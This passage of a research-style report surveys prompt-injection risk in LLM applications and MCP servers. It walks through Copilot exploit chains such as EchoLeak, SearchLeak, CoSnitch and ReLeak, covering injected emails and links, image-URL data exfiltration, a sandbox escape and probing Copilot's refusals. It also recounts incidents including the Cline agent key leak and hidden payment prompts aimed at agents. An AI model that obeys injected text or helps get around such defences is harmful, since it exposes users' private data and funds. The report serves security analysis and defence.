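The email figure is the most worrying, because a worker who connects a mailbox gives the tool both private data and text from strangers, two of the three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. The third part is a way to send data out, and whether the tool has one depends on what else it can do. Okta's question didn't distinguish tools that can only read mail from those that can also send it.

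Everyone in the sample had worked with AI in the previous three months, and Okta's research firm recruited people in data-oriented roles such as accounting, marketing and technical work, so these figures aren't shares of all workers. The question covered anything a worker had ever allowed, which includes connections that people tried once and removed, but it left out connections made by someone else. A company's IT department can connect an assistant to every mailbox without asking each employee, and a customer-service chatbot can query a database that no office worker ever linked to it.

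Executives surveyed by Okta reported even wider use, with some 92% saying their organisations made moderate or widespread use of autonomous agents. But the question gave Microsoft Copilot and GitHub Copilot as examples, and many people use these as assistants that suggest text or code for a human to accept. The 92% could therefore include executives whose staff use the tools only in that way.

### Counts of MCP servers

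MCP servers are easier to count because many appear in public lists. In December 2025, Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* reported more than 10,000 active public servers. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, downloaded the whole official registry in August 2026 and found 21,643 servers. By 5 December 2026, AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* listed 78,140, nearly all from the same registry. Some of the increase between the last two counts may be because the two compilers removed duplicates differently.

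A listed server may have no users. AgentMarketIndex has install counts for only 24,806 of its listings, and the counts for the other 53,334 are unknown. The listings with counts had about 99 million installs in 30 days, but ten of them accounted for 64 million. In Kraishan's census, the median server had one star on GitHub, where most developers publish their code, and 7,156 had none. He also cites Hechuan Guo and colleagues, who crawled six unofficial marketplaces and judged more than half of the listed projects invalid or of little value.

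Other researchers count servers that answer over the internet. According to Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, the scanning company Censys had detected more than 21,000 public MCP endpoints by May 2026. This is close to Kraishan's total, but the two counts cover different populations. Most registry entries are for packages that users run on their own machines, which an internet scan cannot detect, and a live server may not be listed in any registry. Counts of live servers also go out of date quickly. Of the 464 that Padilla confirmed on 21 July 2026, 193 no longer answered three days later.

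Usage has grown faster than any of these counts. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads*, reports that monthly downloads of developers' kits for the protocol rose from about 90 million to more than 700 million in a year. Automated systems download the same package repeatedly, so this figure is a poor guide to the number of applications. The Agentic AI Foundation, which runs the protocol, reports in *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) that ChatGPT users made 98 times as many MCP tool calls in August 2026 as in January. The foundation gave no starting number, but an increase of that size means that adoption surveys from 2025 describe a time when applications were much less connected.

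None of the MCP counts include private servers inside companies or connections made by other methods. For example, an email assistant with a built-in link to its user's mailbox may not use an MCP server.

### The first tests of real products

In 2023, researchers published HouYi, a prompt injection attack that needs no knowledge of an application's internal workings, and tested it on 36 commercial applications. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian cite the study for its explicit comparison with older web injection, and count it among the work confirming that LLMs can be manipulated "reliably and at scale". The study moved the discussion from demonstrations to software that people were using, but 36 products are far too few to estimate a rate for the whole market.

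In another early project, LLMSmith, Tong Liu and colleagues investigated whether text typed by a user could pass through the model and run as code. They examined frameworks, the shared libraries developers use to build LLM applications. An automated analysis of the source code traced possible paths from user input to functions that execute code, and the team then tried to exploit those paths with prompts. They reported 20 vulnerabilities in 11 frameworks, and 11 of the flaws received CVE entries.

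A flaw in a framework can affect every application built on it, so 20 flaws could mean thousands of vulnerable products or very few, depending on how many developers used the faulty function and whether they let untrusted text reach it. Pedro and colleagues' experiments with LangChain showed what could go wrong with an unrestricted database account, but they also didn't measure how many developers had set one up.

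Later studies are far larger but tend to measure something narrower, because researchers can't safely attempt data theft on a thousand products they don't own.

### Prompt leakage in 1,200 applications

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of finished applications, described in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*. They used direct prompt injection to try to make the applications reveal their system messages, which developers normally hide from users.

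The researchers chose 200 applications on each of six platforms: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, and agent-building services from Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. They considered popularity, function and category when choosing. They collected attack queries published by security communities and sent each query to each application ten times.

They could not easily tell when they had succeeded, because the real system message was secret. Where they could reach a developer, they asked for confirmation. Otherwise, they required the same query to produce consistent text in at least seven of ten tries, and two researchers then reviewed the logs separately. The second method is weaker because a model might repeatedly invent the same plausible instructions, although seven matching answers make that less likely.

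Of the 1,200 applications, 1,064 (89%) leaked their prompts, and the rate ranged from 81% to 93.5% depending on the platform. About 52% of the developers whose applications leaked had included instructions not to reveal the prompt, and some had marked it as confidential.

Most of the leaks were not very damaging. Every leaked prompt exposed the application's working rules, which would help a competitor copy it. Smaller shares revealed something more sensitive:

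| Content of the leaked prompt | Share of leaking applications |
|---|---|
| Workflow details, such as how the application calls its tools | 5.1% |
| Material from a private knowledge base | 4.7% |
| The developer's personal details | 2.9% |
| Access secrets, such as keys to other services | 1.6% |
| Internal safety rules for the underlying model | 0.8% |

The access secrets are the most serious, and they affect about 17 applications (1.6%). One was a popular travel planner whose developer had put the key for a mapping service in the prompt, so anyone who extracted the prompt could use the service at the developer's expense. The developer could have prevented this by following the ordinary programming rule of keeping keys out of text that a user might see.

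Despite its size, the study provides limited evidence about tools. Four of the platforms let developers add tools and workflows, while the GPT Store and Poe mostly host applications that are little more than a prompt. Yang and colleagues anonymised the platforms in their results, so readers can't compare the two groups. They also didn't test whether an outsider's document could make any of the applications misuse a tool. An application that reveals its instructions might still refuse to send an email for an attacker, or be unable to send one.

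### Scans of MCP servers

Most studies of MCP servers examine source code, and a few contact live machines. Kraishan's census is one of the larger code scans, and he did more than most to check his results for errors. He obtained code for 14,353 of the 21,643 registered servers and ran a scanner that searched for 31 suspicious patterns in eight classes. It found at least one pattern in 15.2% of the servers, and 11.1% had at least one finding he rated high severity.

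He then checked 294 of the findings by hand and found that 165 were real. The share varied widely by class. Only 7 of 42 command injection findings were real, because the scanner had to estimate whether text could reach the operating system, compared with 33 of 42 findings about tokens passed from one service to another. Multiplying each class by its share of real findings lowered the high-severity figure to roughly 7.6%.

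| Class | Flagged by the scanner | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Open to the network without a login | 9.57% | 6.83% |
| Software dependency with no fixed version | 2.96% | 2.75% |
| Fetches any web address it is given | 1.33% | 0.95% |
| Passes on a caller's access token | 0.68% | 0.54% |
| Careless handling of secrets | 0.69% | 0.26% |
| Broader permissions than needed | 0.88% | 0.21% |
| Command injection | 1.06% | 0.18% |
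| Hidden instructions in tool descriptions | 0% | — |

Nearly all of the high-severity total comes from servers open to the network, an ordinary configuration mistake that Kraishan blames on the default settings in common templates. Even the corrected figure counts suspicious code rather than proven weaknesses. He did all the checking alone and never ran the servers, so some of the "open" ones may be protected by a company firewall. The correction also removes false alarms without adding flaws that the scanner missed, although he found only two of those in 120 files it had marked as clean.

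Kraishan found no hidden instructions in tool descriptions, which Invariant Labs' experiments had made the best-known attack on MCP, in any of the registry's 14,353 servers. From this he calculates that the true rate is at most 0.027%. That limit is probably too low, because the scanner managed to extract tool descriptions from only 4,238 of 13,051 repositories. If only those count, the same formula gives a limit of about 0.09%. This is still very rare, but the scanner could recognise only obvious wording, which an attacker who wanted to stay hidden would avoid.

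Kraishan also checked whether servers change after people install them. Of 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 40.6% had changed their description or destination while keeping the same identifiers, and 370 had moved to a different internet host. He thinks most of the moves were routine, but a user's software gets no warning of a move, and a hijacked server would look the same. The registry doesn't record tool descriptions, so nobody can use it to check for the later rewrites that Invariant Labs warned about. Servers that had changed silently had about three times the odds of a high-severity finding. Kraishan suggests that silent changes and high-severity findings are both signs of careless development.

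Padilla tested live servers instead. In July 2026 he gathered addresses from 11 sources, confirmed 640 working MCP servers and ran active tests on 414 of them. He reports that 91.8% of the 414 did not use OAuth, the standard way of letting a program access an account without giving it the password. Padilla is affiliated with a security firm, CobaltoSec, and wrote the testing software himself, which he has released publicly.

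The nine in ten servers without OAuth were not necessarily open, although Padilla at one point calls them unauthenticated, because a server without OAuth may still require a password-like key. In the one scan where he counted servers whose tools anyone could call without a credential, he found 106 of 464, or 23%. That is a much better estimate of how many were open, and it is still bad. Across all 640 servers, he also counted 687 tools whose names or descriptions indicated that they would run operating-system commands without asking for a login.

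Prompt injection was a small part of what Padilla found. His tests flagged 22 of the 414 servers (5%) for it, 38 for command injection and 47 for what he calls tool poisoning. Kraishan found no tool poisoning, but used the term more narrowly, for instructions that someone had already hidden in a tool's description. Padilla's category also includes servers that let a tester insert a false tool definition and servers whose tools changed during a session, weaknesses that can exist without anyone having planted anything.

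Older scans used different definitions. Kraishan cites Hasan and colleagues, who analysed the code of open-source servers, and Li and Gao, who focused on registry entries and misleading names. Padilla cites Zhou and colleagues, who contacted live servers but checked only how they handled logins.

| Study | What it examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | Code of 1,899 servers | General software vulnerabilities | 7.2% |
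| Li and Gao | 67,057 entries in six registries | Vulnerable servers | 833 servers |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live servers | No OAuth login | A majority |
| Kraishan | Code of 14,353 servers | High-severity code patterns | About 7.6%, corrected |
| Padilla | 414 live servers | Flaws worth reporting to the developer | 68 flaws |

The close match between 7.2% and 7.6% is probably a coincidence. Hasan and colleagues counted different flaws in a different population, and Kraishan warns that differences in how scanners are tuned may affect published rates as much as differences between the servers do.

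### Advisories, CVEs and bug bounties

Another way to count flaws is to count reports of them. Padilla filed his 68 findings as security advisories on GitHub. When he wrote, 19 were public and 49 were still confidential while developers worked on repairs. These advisories are better evidence than a scanner's raw output because he reviewed the strongest findings by hand and built a working demonstration for each of the more serious ones. Not all 68 are prompt injection, since they include older web flaws such as SQL injection.

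CVE counts have a similar labelling problem. CVE-2024-5184, which Yang and colleagues mention, plainly involves prompt injection, because crafted prompts could bypass an email assistant's controls and make it reveal its system message. But CVE-2025-5277, which Snyk found, is a command injection flaw, even though an attacker would probably exploit it through a coding assistant. The 11 CVEs from LLMSmith are just as hard to classify, because the attacker's text passes through a model but the damage comes from code that trusts the model's output. A count of entries described as prompt injection will therefore miss many flaws that an injection can exploit, but widening it to every flaw in LLM software will add many unrelated ones.

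Vendors differ on whether they record the same behaviour in the same kind of application as a vulnerability. Yang and colleagues reported the leaks they found to all six platforms, which all acknowledged them. Alibaba and Baidu rated the problem as medium severity and gave some recognition through their bug bounty programmes, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws. The other four assigned no severity. OpenAI's published policy is that model safety issues "do not fit well within a bug bounty program" because they are not separate bugs with a direct fix. If bounty payments for prompt injection rise from one year to the next, it may be because more programmes have started to accept such reports.

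Penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their own systems, can examine private applications that academic scans can't reach. But clients choose what gets tested, and they are more likely to pay for tests of something new, important or already under suspicion. Firms that publish totals from this work also sell it, so they benefit from reporting high failure rates. Their findings may still be accurate, but this commercial interest is a reason to check how many applications a firm tested and whether it counted applications or individual findings, since one badly built application can produce dozens of findings.

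### Why the percentages cannot be pooled

It would be meaningless to average these results or to multiply the share of workers who connected their email by the share of applications that failed a test.

None of the samples is random. Yang and colleagues picked applications partly for their popularity, Kraishan could scan only servers with public code, and Padilla could test only servers that answered. None of the three samples would include a bank's internal assistant, for example. Applications on one platform may also share the same underlying model, so 200 leaks there can reflect a single weakness. The 1,200 applications that Yang and colleagues tested across six platforms may therefore be closer to six independent observations.

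The flaws also differ in kind. A missing login on an MCP server lets an attacker call its tools directly, with no model involved. This is a serious flaw, but fixing it wouldn't stop an attacker from manipulating an assistant through an email. An MCP server with perfect code can still return a web page containing an injection, which the application reading the page may follow. A scan of the server's code can't detect this weakness, because it lies in the combination of the model, the page and any other connected tools.

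Most of the 1,064 prompt leaks exposed instructions that the developer would have preferred to keep private, but no customer data. Calling them breaches would be wrong in nearly every case, and the 89% leak rate does not measure how likely an application is to expose someone's files.

Studies can report very different rates even for flaws they call by the same name. Padilla's tests flagged command injection on 9% of live servers, while Kraishan's corrected estimate is 0.18% of registered ones, a fiftyfold difference. Internet-facing servers may have the flaw more often. Live testing may also catch flaws that a search through code misses, and some of Padilla's flags may be false alarms, since he reviewed by hand only the findings that his software rated most certain. The published figures don't show how much each of these contributes to the difference.

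Scans count an abandoned weekend project and a server with millions of installs equally. High-severity findings were less common in the most popular tenth of Kraishan's servers, at 7.5% compared with 11.1% overall before correction, so the overall rate may overstate the average user's risk. But ten listings account for two thirds of measured installs, and a serious flaw in any of them would affect more users than thousands of flaws in servers that nobody runs.

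None of these studies measured the share of connected applications in which a stranger's text can cause a harmful action. To measure it, researchers would have to test a random sample of all applications in use, including private ones, with their real permissions. The owners would have to agree, and those who did would probably be the ones most confident that their applications would pass.

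## What have researchers demonstrated in widely used products?

The overall rate is unknown, but security researchers have shown that a stranger's text can do harm in particular products. The best-documented cases are in Microsoft's Copilot assistants. Researchers reported these flaws privately and published their accounts after Microsoft had fixed them, and none of the flaws has a known victim.

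### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a workplace assistant that answers employees' questions using their organisation's messages and files. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security's research department, Aim Labs, publicly disclosed a flaw in it called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how it worked.

When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches their mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats, and adds whatever looks relevant to the prompt. Anyone can email an employee, so a stranger with no access to the company's Copilot can still get a message into the same prompt as confidential documents.

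The attacker had to send only one email, from any address. The employee didn't have to open it, but had to ask Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email. The researchers made retrieval more likely by writing a long email that touched on many ordinary workplace subjects. Copilot retrieved their test email in response to questions on various topics, though Ravia gives no figure for how often.

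Microsoft had put several defences between such an email and the data, and the researchers got past all of them:

| Defence | Purpose | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Block prompt injections before they reach the model | The email read like instructions to an employee |
| Link filter | Remove links to outside sites from answers | It missed some ways of writing a link |
| Browser policy on images | Load images only from approved sites | An approved Microsoft service would fetch outside addresses |
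| Source references | Show which messages an answer drew on | The email could make Copilot leave it out |

Copilot's answer included an image address containing private information, and the browser sent that information out when it automatically requested the image. Earlier versions of the attack needed the employee either to click a link or to accept an invitation to an unfamiliar website, but the researchers kept looking until they found a route that required neither.

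An attacker could have taken anything in Copilot's prompt at that moment, including the chat history and any messages or files Copilot had retrieved for the conversation, but not other documents the employee was allowed to open.

Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finalised its patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft called the flaw "AI command injection" in its advisory. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reports that the flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale, and that customers did not need to take any action.

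Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. He also writes that any organisation using Copilot was very likely at risk until the repair, since no setting would have prevented the attack. EchoLeak was a severe and widespread flaw with no known incident. Outsiders cannot check Microsoft's statement that no customers were affected, because the assistant and the service that fetched the images both ran on its systems.

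### How new was EchoLeak?

Aim Labs presented EchoLeak as the first zero-click flaw in a major AI application to cause concrete security damage. It also proposed the term "LLM scope violation" for cases in which untrusted text makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent. The analogy Ravia draws from older software is essentially Hardy's confused deputy.

He argues for a separate term because narrow categories help engineers build targeted defences. For example, stack overflows are one kind of buffer overflow, an old class of memory error, and naming them separately helped programmers develop a specific protection against them. Aim Security was selling a product to detect scope violations, so it stood to gain if customers accepted the category.

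Willison (2025) saw less novelty in EchoLeak, calling it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products and another case of the lethal trifecta. Ravia would presumably reply that earlier attacks needed the user to point the chatbot at malicious material, or could extract only certain data. EchoLeak had neither limit, so the victim had much less chance of avoiding it.

*EchoLeak*, an academic case study by Reddy and Gujral, calls the exploit it describes the first "real-world" one of its kind. Here "real-world" means that the product and the flaw were real, but the people who exploited the flaw were researchers testing it.

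### Flaws that needed one click

In January 2026 Varonis, a data-security company, disclosed a flaw called Reprompt in the consumer version of Copilot. When a user clicked a link, Copilot ran a prompt that the attacker had put in the link's address. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) reports that the researchers extracted the user's name, location and details of events from the chat history. The attack continued after the user closed the chat.

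This kind of injection is hard to classify as direct or indirect. The user submits the text, as in a direct injection, but an outsider wrote it and the user may never see it. It resembles the copy-and-paste case that Greshake and colleagues described in 2023.

Varonis then found that the technique also worked in the business product. Its *SearchLeak* (15 June 2026) describes three weaknesses in Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search, which searches an organisation's mail, meetings and files. Copilot treated text in a link as instructions. The browser could load an image from Copilot's answer before a safety step made the answer harmless. Microsoft's Bing, an approved image source, would fetch an address on an outside server and so pass the data to that server.

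The link led to a genuine Microsoft site, so ordinary phishing filters were unlikely to block it. Varonis argues that the attack needed all three weaknesses, two of which were types of bug that web developers had known about for years. This fits Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's view that attackers often reach an old flaw through the model.

SearchLeak gave an attacker more choice than EchoLeak did, because the attacker could use the injected prompt to choose what Copilot searched for. Varonis lists security codes, meeting notes, salary information and acquisition plans among the things at risk, but this list describes what Copilot could access, not what the researchers took from a company. Varonis's worked example takes only the title of one email, though even that could be serious because a title can contain a login code.

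Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) says that Varonis called SearchLeak critical, while Microsoft scored it 6.5, or medium, partly because the victim had to click. Varonis says the "critical" rating came from Microsoft. Both accounts could be right, because Microsoft gives flaws both a severity label and a CVSS score, and the two don't always match. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, mentions no active exploitation. Microsoft fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-42824, on its own servers.

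### CoSnitch

In August, Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) described a third flaw. It affects Copilot Personal, the consumer product in which the company had found Reprompt. The researchers discovered the flaw largely by talking to Copilot. When Copilot refused a request, they asked about the reason it gave, and the answers gradually revealed how its defences worked. Varonis calls this "meta-hacking".

TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes a chain of three weaknesses, which Microsoft recorded as CVE-2026-24301 with a severity score of 8.8. As with Reprompt, an attacker's prompt could start as soon as the victim clicked a link. If the victim hadn't connected any apps, the attack reached only what they had shared with Copilot. If they had connected Gmail, Google Drive and a calendar, it could also reach passwords in old emails, stored files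 and appointments.

The remaining weakness allowed indirect prompt injection. If Copilot summarised a malicious web page, the page could add instructions to Copilot's permanent memory of the user. Changing a password or ending a login session would not remove the instructions.

Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its servers in mid-August 2026 without saying what it had changed. TechRadar speculates that Microsoft may have instructed Copilot not to explain its guardrails. That would make similar flaws harder to find, but it wouldn't by itself stop a link from running a prompt. Varonis found no evidence that anyone had abused the flaw.

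### ReLeak

*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot as a follow-up one year after EchoLeak. Cato AI Labs published the attacks on 3 December 2026. The same team had published EchoLeak as Aim Labs, before Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025.

Two days later TechRadar covered the attacks, which Cato's researchers had built, in Fadilpašić (2026), *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*. The headline, which also referred to a "campaign" to steal data from victims, would lead most readers to think that criminals were responsible. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, a report for the Russian site SecurityLab, says that Cato knew of no affected customers or real attacks. Ars Technica had also called the people behind Reprompt "hackers", but identified them in the next sentence as researchers from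 Varonis.

All three attacks began as EchoLeak did, with an email that Copilot retrieved while answering an ordinary question. They differed in how the data got out:

- **Images.** Copilot put private information in an image address, and Bing's servers passed it to an outside site (CVE-2026-124115).
- **Generated files.** Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file that contained the information in a link. Microsoft's background processing then contacted the outside address (CVE-2026-124132).
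- **Code.** Copilot can run short programs in a sandbox. The researchers got around its network restrictions and sent the data directly to an outside server (CVE-2026-78501).

The file attack would have been particularly hard for an employee to notice because, in Cato's tests, the data left one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, whether or not anyone opened the file. Antipov adds that Microsoft's documentation had guaranteed that the code sandbox allowed no network traffic in either direction, so even a company that had read it carefully would have underestimated its exposure.

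According to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026), Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft repaired the code sandbox on 17 September, the generated files on 11 November and the image route on 15 November. The sandbox repair took at most 50 days, and the other two took roughly three months or more. Customers again had nothing to install.

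According to the introduction to Faisal's article, Microsoft said that no customers were affected by ReLeak. But according to the body of the article, it was Cato that commented, and it said only that it knew of no affected customers. Cato can't inspect other companies' Copilot logs, so the evidence that nobody exploited ReLeak is weaker than for EchoLeak, where Ravia reported a confirmation from Microsoft.

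### The Copilot cases compared

The table covers the flaws with the fullest public accounts. Microsoft made all the repairs on its own servers.

| Flaw and product | Made public | Untrusted input | Data or tool reached | User action needed | Microsoft's response | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | June 2025 | Email | Chat history, retrieved mail and files | Ordinary question | Fixed after about four months | None, confirmed by Microsoft according to Ravia |
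| SearchLeak, Copilot Enterprise Search | June 2026 | Text in a link | Mail, calendar and files | One click | Fixed; scored 6.5 | None reported |
| CoSnitch, Copilot Personal | August 2026 | Text in a link, or a web page | Chats, memory and connected apps | One click, or asking for a summary | Fixed after about eight months; scored 8.8 | None found by Varonis |
| ReLeak (images), Microsoft 365 Copilot | December 2026 | Email | Confidential data the user could access | Ordinary question | Fixed 15 November | None known to Cato |
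| ReLeak (files), Microsoft 365 Copilot | December 2026 | Email | The same data, through file creation | Ordinary question | Fixed 11 November | None known to Cato |
| ReLeak (code), Microsoft 365 Copilot | December 2026 | Email | The same data, through the code sandbox | Ordinary question | Fixed 17 September; scored 8.6 | None known to Cato |

The number of CVEs assigned is a poor guide to the number of separate weaknesses. EchoLeak's main attack, SearchLeak and CoSnitch each combined three vulnerabilities under one CVE. ReLeak's three attacks got one CVE each, although all three started from the same weakness. Someone counting entries would conclude that ReLeak was three times as large as EchoLeak. They might also miss most of ReLeak, because two of its entries were still marked "reserved" when Cato published, with no public details.

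Some flaws are fixed without ever getting a CVE. When a company fixes a flaw on its own servers, customers have nothing to install, so a CVE serves mainly as a public notice. Without one, the public may never hear of the flaw unless its finder writes about it. Microsoft regularly assigns CVEs to these flaws, which makes Copilot's record look worse than that of a product whose maker fixes them silently.

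Vendors do not always treat a successful injection as a flaw to fix. Google listed data theft through Antigravity as a known issue, and Supabase mainly recommended safer settings. These responses may accurately reflect what a vendor can fix, but they leave customers with more of the work of preventing attacks.

### Other Copilots and other vendors

Several more disclosures in 2026 involved products named Copilot. *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a post on Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes attacks on the business and consumer assistants. Rehberger, who also reported the DeepSeek flaw, showed that an attacker could send data out through a web page preview, inject text that set up a tool call for later in the conversation, and plant instructions that persisted in Copilot's memory. He reported the problems in 2025, and Microsoft patched them under CVE-2026-24299.

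In August the security company Rubrik demonstrated an attack that began with a Word document. Knight (2026), in *AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw*, reports that the attack escaped Copilot's sandbox and reached Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. A sandbox is supposed to contain the damage when earlier defenses have failed, so escaping one is a different kind of danger from leaking an email.

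PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* describes an attack on a separate agent, Copilot Cowork, in which a malicious skill could take commands from an attacker's server and send back Outlook mail, SharePoint files and chat history. Filtering incoming email would not have stopped the attack, because the untrusted text came from an add-on.

Other vendors' agents have similar problems. The Information's *Same Flaw Found in Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot* reports that coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft share a flaw. Because four separate companies make these agents, the flaw more likely comes from how coding agents in general treat the material they are given than from one engineering team's carelessness.

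### What the repeated disclosures mean

EchoLeak, SearchLeak and one of the ReLeak attacks all sent private data out of Copilot in the same way. They put the data in an image address and passed it through a Microsoft service that the browser trusted, which was part of Teams in EchoLeak and part of Bing in the later two. Microsoft had restricted where images could come from, but its list of approved sources included services that would contact any outside server on request.

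Varonis described the Bing route publicly in June 2026 and recommended checking approved lists for services like Bing. Antipov writes that ReLeak used a similar channel without requiring a click, and Cato was reporting its findings to Microsoft within about two months of the Varonis article. The June fix therefore did not close off the general route. Microsoft may have fixed another part of the SearchLeak chain and left this one usable, or Cato may have found a way around the fix.

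Fixing one flaw stops an attack that needs three, but it leaves the other two available to the next researcher. Willison observed in 2025 that vendors usually responded by blocking the route by which data left. This can be sensible and is often the quickest repair, but Copilot has since gained the ability to create files and run code, and both abilities gave attackers new routes. Faisal quotes Cato as concluding that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Microsoft's injection classifier, which failed in 2025, also failed to block any of the three ReLeak attacks.

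There is therefore good evidence that Copilot has a persistent design problem, but the number of disclosures is much weaker evidence that the product is getting worse or is less safe than its rivals.

"Copilot" covers several products, and a flaw in the consumer assistant may have little in common with one in Copilot Cowork except the brand. Just two teams, at Varonis and at Cato (formerly Aim), found Reprompt and every flaw in the table. A team that has spent months learning how one assistant works can find later flaws with less effort than the first. Both companies also sell security products and can advertise them with striking disclosures, which gives their teams a reason to return to an assistant whose name attracts attention.

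Finding flaws has also become easier. Cato's researchers directed AI agents to write test scenarios, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt. Varonis got much of its information from Copilot itself. Methods like these would have produced more disclosures in 2026 than in 2025 even if the number of flaws had stayed the same. Attackers can use them too, so the extra scrutiny is only partly reassuring.

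Researchers would have to test Copilot and competing assistants with the same permissions, methods and effort to tell how much of the record of published flaws reflects weak design and how much reflects the attention a product gets. A rival with no published flaws may be better built, but it may also have fewer researchers examining it, or its maker may fix the flaws they find without disclosing them.

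## Which incidents have caused real damage?

The Copilot flaws have no known victims, but people have lost accounts, databases and money in other incidents involving LLM applications. Most of those incidents did not involve prompt injection.

The incidents fall into three kinds: those where injected text led an agent to act, those where attackers used an AI tool by other means, such as a stolen key, and those where an agent did the damage with no attacker involved. Here, an incident counts as confirmed if the affected company has acknowledged it, reported if investigators or journalists have described it, and alleged if somebody claims a loss without evidence connecting it to the attack.

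### The unauthorised Cline release

On 17 February 2026 somebody published an unauthorised version of Cline, an AI coding tool. Developers can install Cline as a code editor add-on or as a command-line program from npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) traces the problem to 21 December 2025, when the company set up a Claude-based agent to sort the bug reports on its GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent could run commands.

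The agent could read Cline's code and edit bug reports, but it couldn't change the code. However, it shared temporary storage with an automated job that published new versions every night and had access to the publishing keys. An outsider who got the agent to run commands could tamper with the stored files and wait for the nightly job to load them.

The security researcher Adnan Khan found this flaw and reported it privately on 1 January. Cline did nothing until he published his findings on 9 February. It then removed the agent within half an hour and began replacing its keys, but staff deleted the wrong npm key and left the exposed one working. When they checked npm's management page, it showed no active keys. Eight days later somebody used the exposed key to publish a version of the command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, the agent that runs with full system privileges on its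 user's computer. Cline took about eight hours to replace that version.

The damage seems to have been small. Cline found no theft of user data and no other change to the program. It also says that OpenClaw poses no security risk, which understates the risk of software with that much access. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), a post on the grith.ai blog, reports about 4,000 downloads. The number of machines may be lower than the title suggests, because one machine can download a package several times.

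Cline confirms the release, the key it failed to delete, and the flaw that could have exposed that key, but doesn't say outright that anyone stole the key by prompt injection. The grith.ai post does say so, and Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that an unknown actor exploited the same flaw eight days after Khan's disclosure. That timing can't be quite right, because Cline had removed the agent by then. Any injection must have happened earlier, and the attacker must have kept the key until 17 February. Khan says in a note reproduced by the AI Incident Database that he tested the attack only on a copy of the project.

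Injection is still the most likely explanation, because Cline's account describes no other way the key could have leaked. However, it has only been reported, while the release is confirmed.

### Alibaba Cloud's instructions to agents

A case from December 2026 is unusual because the company that sent the injected text has admitted it. A developer had an AI agent running routine queries through Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool. After about an hour, the tool answered some queries with instructions to the agent. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the agent was told to provide the user's login name and IP address, the agent's model, and the orders it was working under.

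Alibaba Cloud said this was a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, triggered by the user's high rate of requests. It promised to stop sending such information as prompts. Its explanation doesn't account for why the developer later got the same response to a single request.

The developer handed over nothing. There is no evidence that any other agent handed over data, though the company hasn't said whether it received any. This is a confirmed attempt with no known victim. It is also a difficult case for any defence that sorts sources into trusted and untrusted, because the text came from the user's own supplier over a connection with a valid certificate.

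### Claims of stolen money

The security company Zscaler found websites with hidden instructions for AI agents to pay a small sum in cryptocurrency for a fake access key. The attacker's wallet had received larger payments, which Zscaler thought might have come from earlier attacks. The trade publication SC Media confirms that none matched the amount requested. The site also showed its payment options to human visitors, so even a matching payment could have come from a person.

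These websites nevertheless appear in the OECD's incident monitor as having caused "financial losses", in an entry with an AI-generated summary, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026). The attempts were real, but the losses are only alleged, so a count of the monitor's entries would include a theft that Zscaler did not find.

It is better established that AIXBT, an AI agent that trades cryptocurrency, lost about $100,000 in ether in March 2025, but the cause is disputed. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) cites two news articles about the loss. According to one headline, somebody scammed the agent into sending the money, while the other reports that a hacker gained access to its control dashboard. If the second is right, this was an ordinary break-in that didn't depend on the model's susceptibility to injected text.

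Brodt and colleagues also describe what they call the first real-world financial impact of such attacks. In November 2024, somebody used direct prompt injection to get $47,000 out of a cryptocurrency wallet controlled by an AI agent called Freysa, on the 482nd attempt. The payout was not a theft, because Freysa was a public game in which players paid for each try at talking the agent into releasing the prize.

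### The 36 cases reviewed by Brodt and colleagues

Freysa is one of 36 studies and incidents, dating from February 2023 to January 2026, that Brodt and colleagues reviewed. They argue that prompt injection has become just the opening move in longer attacks, which they call "promptware", meaning malicious software in the form of a prompt. They divide these attacks into seven stages:

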